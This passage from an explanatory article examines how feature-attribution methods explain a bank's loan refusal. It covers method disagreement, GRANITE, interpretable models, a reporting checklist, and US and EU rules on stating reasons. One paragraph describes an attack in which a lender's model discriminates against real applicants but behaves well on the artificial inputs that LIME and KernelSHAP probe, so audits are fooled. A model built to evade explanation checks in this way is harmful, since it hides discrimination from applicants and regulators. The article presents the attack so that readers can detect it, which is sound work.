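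Training a model so that its explanations agree doesn't help explain a decision the bank has already made, because it produces a different model. The method also requires a model with gradients, which rules out the boosted trees that many lenders use. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test whether people made better judgements with the new explanations.

### Splitting the data into regions

GRANITE, a method by Herbinger and colleagues, searches for groups of cases in which two attribution methods agree. It splits the data repeatedly, like a decision tree, choosing splits that reduce the average difference between the two attributions. It then recomputes both attributions within each group, using only that group's data as the reference.

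In their example with the term 3·x₁·x₂, where x₂ is either 1 or −1, x₁ has one effect on its own and another when all other features are present. After the data is split on x₂, both effects are 3·x₁ where x₂ is 1 and −3·x₁ where x₂ is −1. The methods then agree, and the split shows that x₂ reverses the effect of x₁. A similar split can remove disagreement between marginal and conditional SHAP if the correlation between two features disappears within each group.

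These explanations are useful only if the reader also sees how the groups were defined. If the bank splits its applicants by debt, everyone in the refused applicant's group has high debts and already receives the penalty. When the applicant is compared with a typical member of that group, SHAP and occlusion both give −0.9 for savings, −0.5 for job tenure, and 0 for late payments and debts. Although the two methods agree, a letter based on this list alone would leave out the penalty that lowered the applicant's score by 2 points.

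Each further split also leaves fewer cases in a group and makes the explanation longer, so Herbinger and colleagues want the groups to be few and easy to describe. A developer studying a whole model can use GRANITE to see where an interaction occurs, but direct queries revealed the same interaction with less work when only a single refusal had to be explained.

### Errors that agreement can hide

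When attribution methods agree, the choice between them matters less, so Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that agreement can serve as a sanity check. However, methods that agree can still share an error.

Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits the unrealistic altered inputs LIME and KernelSHAP use. A dishonest lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on those inputs. Both methods would then produce harmless-looking explanations, and their agreement would make the model look more trustworthy. A better test would be to compare the model's decisions on realistic pairs of applicants who differ only in the protected characteristic.

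Agreement between two methods is some evidence that a result doesn't depend on the choice of method, but it is weaker evidence when a developer has trained the model to make the methods agree. A developer who does this should judge the explanations with tests that the training did not reward, such as planted features.

Forcing explanations to agree can also remove useful information. In the loan example, the remaining disagreement between SHAP and occlusion revealed that late payments and debts shared one penalty. An analyst who had averaged the lists, or switched to methods that agreed, would have had no reason to test late payments and debts together.

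### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Schwarzschild and colleagues list several kinds of interpretable model, including generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, and falling rule lists, which are ordered if-then rules. They also mention the objection that such models may lose too much accuracy, especially compared with large general-purpose models.

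How much accuracy a lender would lose by using an interpretable model depends on its data. Networks beat linear models on all three of Schwarzschild and colleagues' datasets, but linear models are only the simplest interpretable option. A lender can measure the difference by training an additive model or a rule list on its own loan files and comparing the losses from bad loans and wrong refusals.

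Nobody has to estimate what a readable model does. The bank could print its penalty rule in the refusal letter, where the applicant would see that late payments and high debts together lower the score by 2 points. An attribution can't express this in one number per feature. But a readable model doesn't settle every disagreement, because the bank still has to decide whom to compare the applicant with.

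### A checklist for reporting an attribution

Whichever method the bank chooses, another analyst should be able to reproduce and interpret the attribution. Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item checklist for this. The right-hand column shows each item applied to the SHAP list for the refused loan.

| Item | What to state | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training data and explained output | The bank's formula; the score before the cut-off |
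| R2 | Features, grouping and display | Four separate features with signed scores |
| R3 | Baseline | Typical applicant, (0.5, 3.5, 0, 0) |
| R4 | Value function or altered inputs | Unknown features take the typical applicant's values |
| R5 | Path or sampling strategy | All 16 combinations of features |
| R6 | Mathematical properties | Among others, scores add up to −3.4 |
| R7 | Approximation error, samples and seeds | Exact, with no sampling |
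| R8 | Randomisation test | Not needed for a written formula |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Replacing the top two features adds 2 points; 100 dollars more in savings changes one score by 0.03 |
| R10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | SHAP divides a shared penalty by convention |

The paper's credit example shows that even a completed checklist needs a critical reader. It reports an infidelity of 0.012 for TreeSHAP on a boosted-tree model with 14 features, which is hard to interpret without the scale of the predictions or another method's result. It gives no measure of stability, although R9 calls for one. It also reports a test with "random weights", but a tree model has no network weights to randomise, so the analyst would have to explain what was changed. Retraining on shuffled labels would be a clearer test.

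The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. It doesn't cover who will use the explanation or what a second method showed. Adding the intended use and any remaining disagreement between methods would make it more helpful to a bank, because these determine which of the conflicting lists is relevant.

### When the law requires reasons

US lenders must be able to tell applicants why they were refused credit. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The Financial Brand's *Banks*, an article for bankers, describes explaining refusals as a particular challenge with models that even a chief executive can't readily explain. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, addressed lenders that use complex algorithms. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the sample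 forms that lenders use for refusal notices.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the regulator's interpretation but left the act and the regulation in place. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), advises companies to document how their policies follow the law itself, and expects federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits to keep shaping what regulators and courts demand.

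A bank must give reasons for the decision it actually made. An average over retrained models doesn't describe that decision, and neither does an explanation chosen because it looks sensible. The bank should explain the deployed model, use the same baseline for all applicants, and record both choices before it sees the results. Otherwise it could change the stated reasons by changing the baseline. The stated reasons also differ from advice. The bank could accurately tell the refused applicant that late payments were a reason, but it shouldn't imply that clearing them alone would lead to approval.

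The most direct study of explanation tools for this purpose comes from FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, and Stanford University. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) evaluated tools from seven companies and several open-source ones. They examined whether the tools produce the information lenders need for refusal notices, fair-lending checks and managing model risk. FinRegLab concludes in a fact sheet on the project, *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, that the tools "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent use. Lenders still need to test a tool on their own model, because even a promising one may give the wrong reasons for a particular applicant. The CFPB has since withdrawn guidance on this subject.

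In the European Union, AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the bank, to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from that organisation when a decision based on the output has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

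In July 2026, the EU published a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, including Article 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter.

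Article 86 therefore seems to apply already, but its effect before December 2027 is uncertain. It covers only high-risk systems listed in an annex to the act, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, but an applicant could reply that the annex already lists credit scoring, so a cautious lender would prepare to answer requests now.

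Article 86 of the EU AI Act also requires the bank to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, so a list of attribution scores isn't enough. Attributions can help explain the main elements, but they can't show whether a loan officer reviewed the system's output or simply followed it. If the bank bought the system, it also needs the vendor to disclose the explained output, the baseline and the value function. Without these details, the bank can't tell whether an attribution of −1 for late payments compares the applicant with a typical customer, an approved one or a row of zeros.
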